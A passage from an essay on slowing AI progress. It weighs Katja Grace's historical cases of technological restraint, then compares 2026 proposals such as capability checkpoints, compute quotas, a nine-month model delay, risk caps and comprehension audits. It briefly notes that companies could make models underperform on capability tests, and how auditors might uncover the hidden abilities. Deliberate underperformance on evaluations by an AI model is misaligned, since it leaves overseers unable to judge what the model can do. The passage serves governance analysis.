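She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without an explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

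Profitable ideas can also go undeveloped for years even when nobody is holding them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. It might therefore be possible to slow AI without a world government. Funders could move money to safer projects, laboratories could agree on precautions, and journals could publish less detail, as physicists arranged for them to do in the 1940s to avoid helping German nuclear research.

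Her examples show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because she chose cases where it did. Most of them also differ from AI because a clinic or a power station has to operate in the open to make money, whereas anyone can copy a trained model and run it in private. Yudkowsky's old distinction applies too, because a ban on cloning succeeds if cloning stays rare, but one secret superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

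Grace's argument is strongest when the aim is delay. A cap that keeps a capability out of reach for 5.7 years doesn't prevent it permanently, but it gives enough time to people who need five years to prepare. A serious restriction would also reduce the profits that fund much of today's research, so methods would probably improve more slowly than the rate assumed in the table, even if the research stayed legal.

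### What the 2026 proposals would have to measure

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies.

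Anyone who wants to slow AI to a chosen pace has to decide what to measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares what would trigger a pause or a new precaution under different proposals. For example, Amodei's plan uses capability checkpoints, while Lifland and his colleagues would limit the computing power that companies use for research.

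| Proposal | What somebody has to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoints | What unreleased models can do | The result depends on the test and the scoring |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | What each company's chips are working on | Customers can use the models for AI research |
| Nine-month delay before a model may help with AI research | When training ended, and which tasks count as AI research | New software can make an old model more useful |
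| Maximum level of risk | The chance of a catastrophe | No past catastrophes to check the estimates against |
| Comprehension audits | Whether staff understand their own work | Work that people understand can still be dangerous |

A capability checkpoint is the most direct of these measures, but it has the same problems as capability tests. For example, a checkpoint at a time horizon of 50 hours would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol under two of METR's three ways of scoring cheating, but not the third. Companies would also have a reason to make models underperform on the tests. Lifland and his colleagues think auditors could detect this by training a model further on research tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appear.

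Under the proposal for compute, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures. The company would have to publish the results of its safety research and nearly all the code, so if it used the safety share to improve its models, it would be paying for research that its competitors get free. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety.

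Publication would make the rule easier to enforce, but it could weaken other restraints. Anyone could use an efficient method that came out of the safety research, including people trying to stay under a compute cap or evade one. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the computing would. It suggests starting with a small safety share, perhaps 5%, and raising it only if the side effects stay small. A company could also pay a customer to generate training data with its models, so the project would ban companies from buying such data or training on what customers do.

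The nine-month delay would apply to the models that companies use in their own AI research. At about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind the newest one. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive while models gained 16 points, going back 11 points would cut their productivity by a factor of about 2.6. If AI had instead made them twice as productive, the factor would be 1.6. The rule would slow companies only a little if AI isn't speeding up research much, and more if it is, so people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have less reason to oppose it.

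An auditor would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government instead name particular kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move its resources to safety work or to new applications of AI. This replaces one broad definition with several narrower ones, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

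Lifland and his colleagues would ideally regulate risk directly, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. They suggest, as an example, a limit of about 1% a month for each company. If three companies each ran a separate 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. They suggest such a high limit because they assume that the risk at full speed would be 75%. These numbers are illustrative, and assessors who disagreed about them could not use past cases to settle the disagreement. They also worry that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

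Bodkin and colleagues would test the researchers instead of the models. An auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a new training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that work would stop until they could. If a tenth of the work would fail, a trial of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's. Requiring these explanations would slow automated research to a speed people can follow, which might be much slower than AI could go alone. But it would not stop researchers from using a dangerous method that they understood.

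China's progress in AI limits how long the United States could use any of these measures alone. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the United States leads by four to eight months. They think China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and methods. An agreement between the two countries could last for years or decades, but each would need to check the other's data centres, and a state can tamper with equipment in ways that a company probably wouldn't. If the agreement had to start before reliable checks were ready, the two governments might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time.
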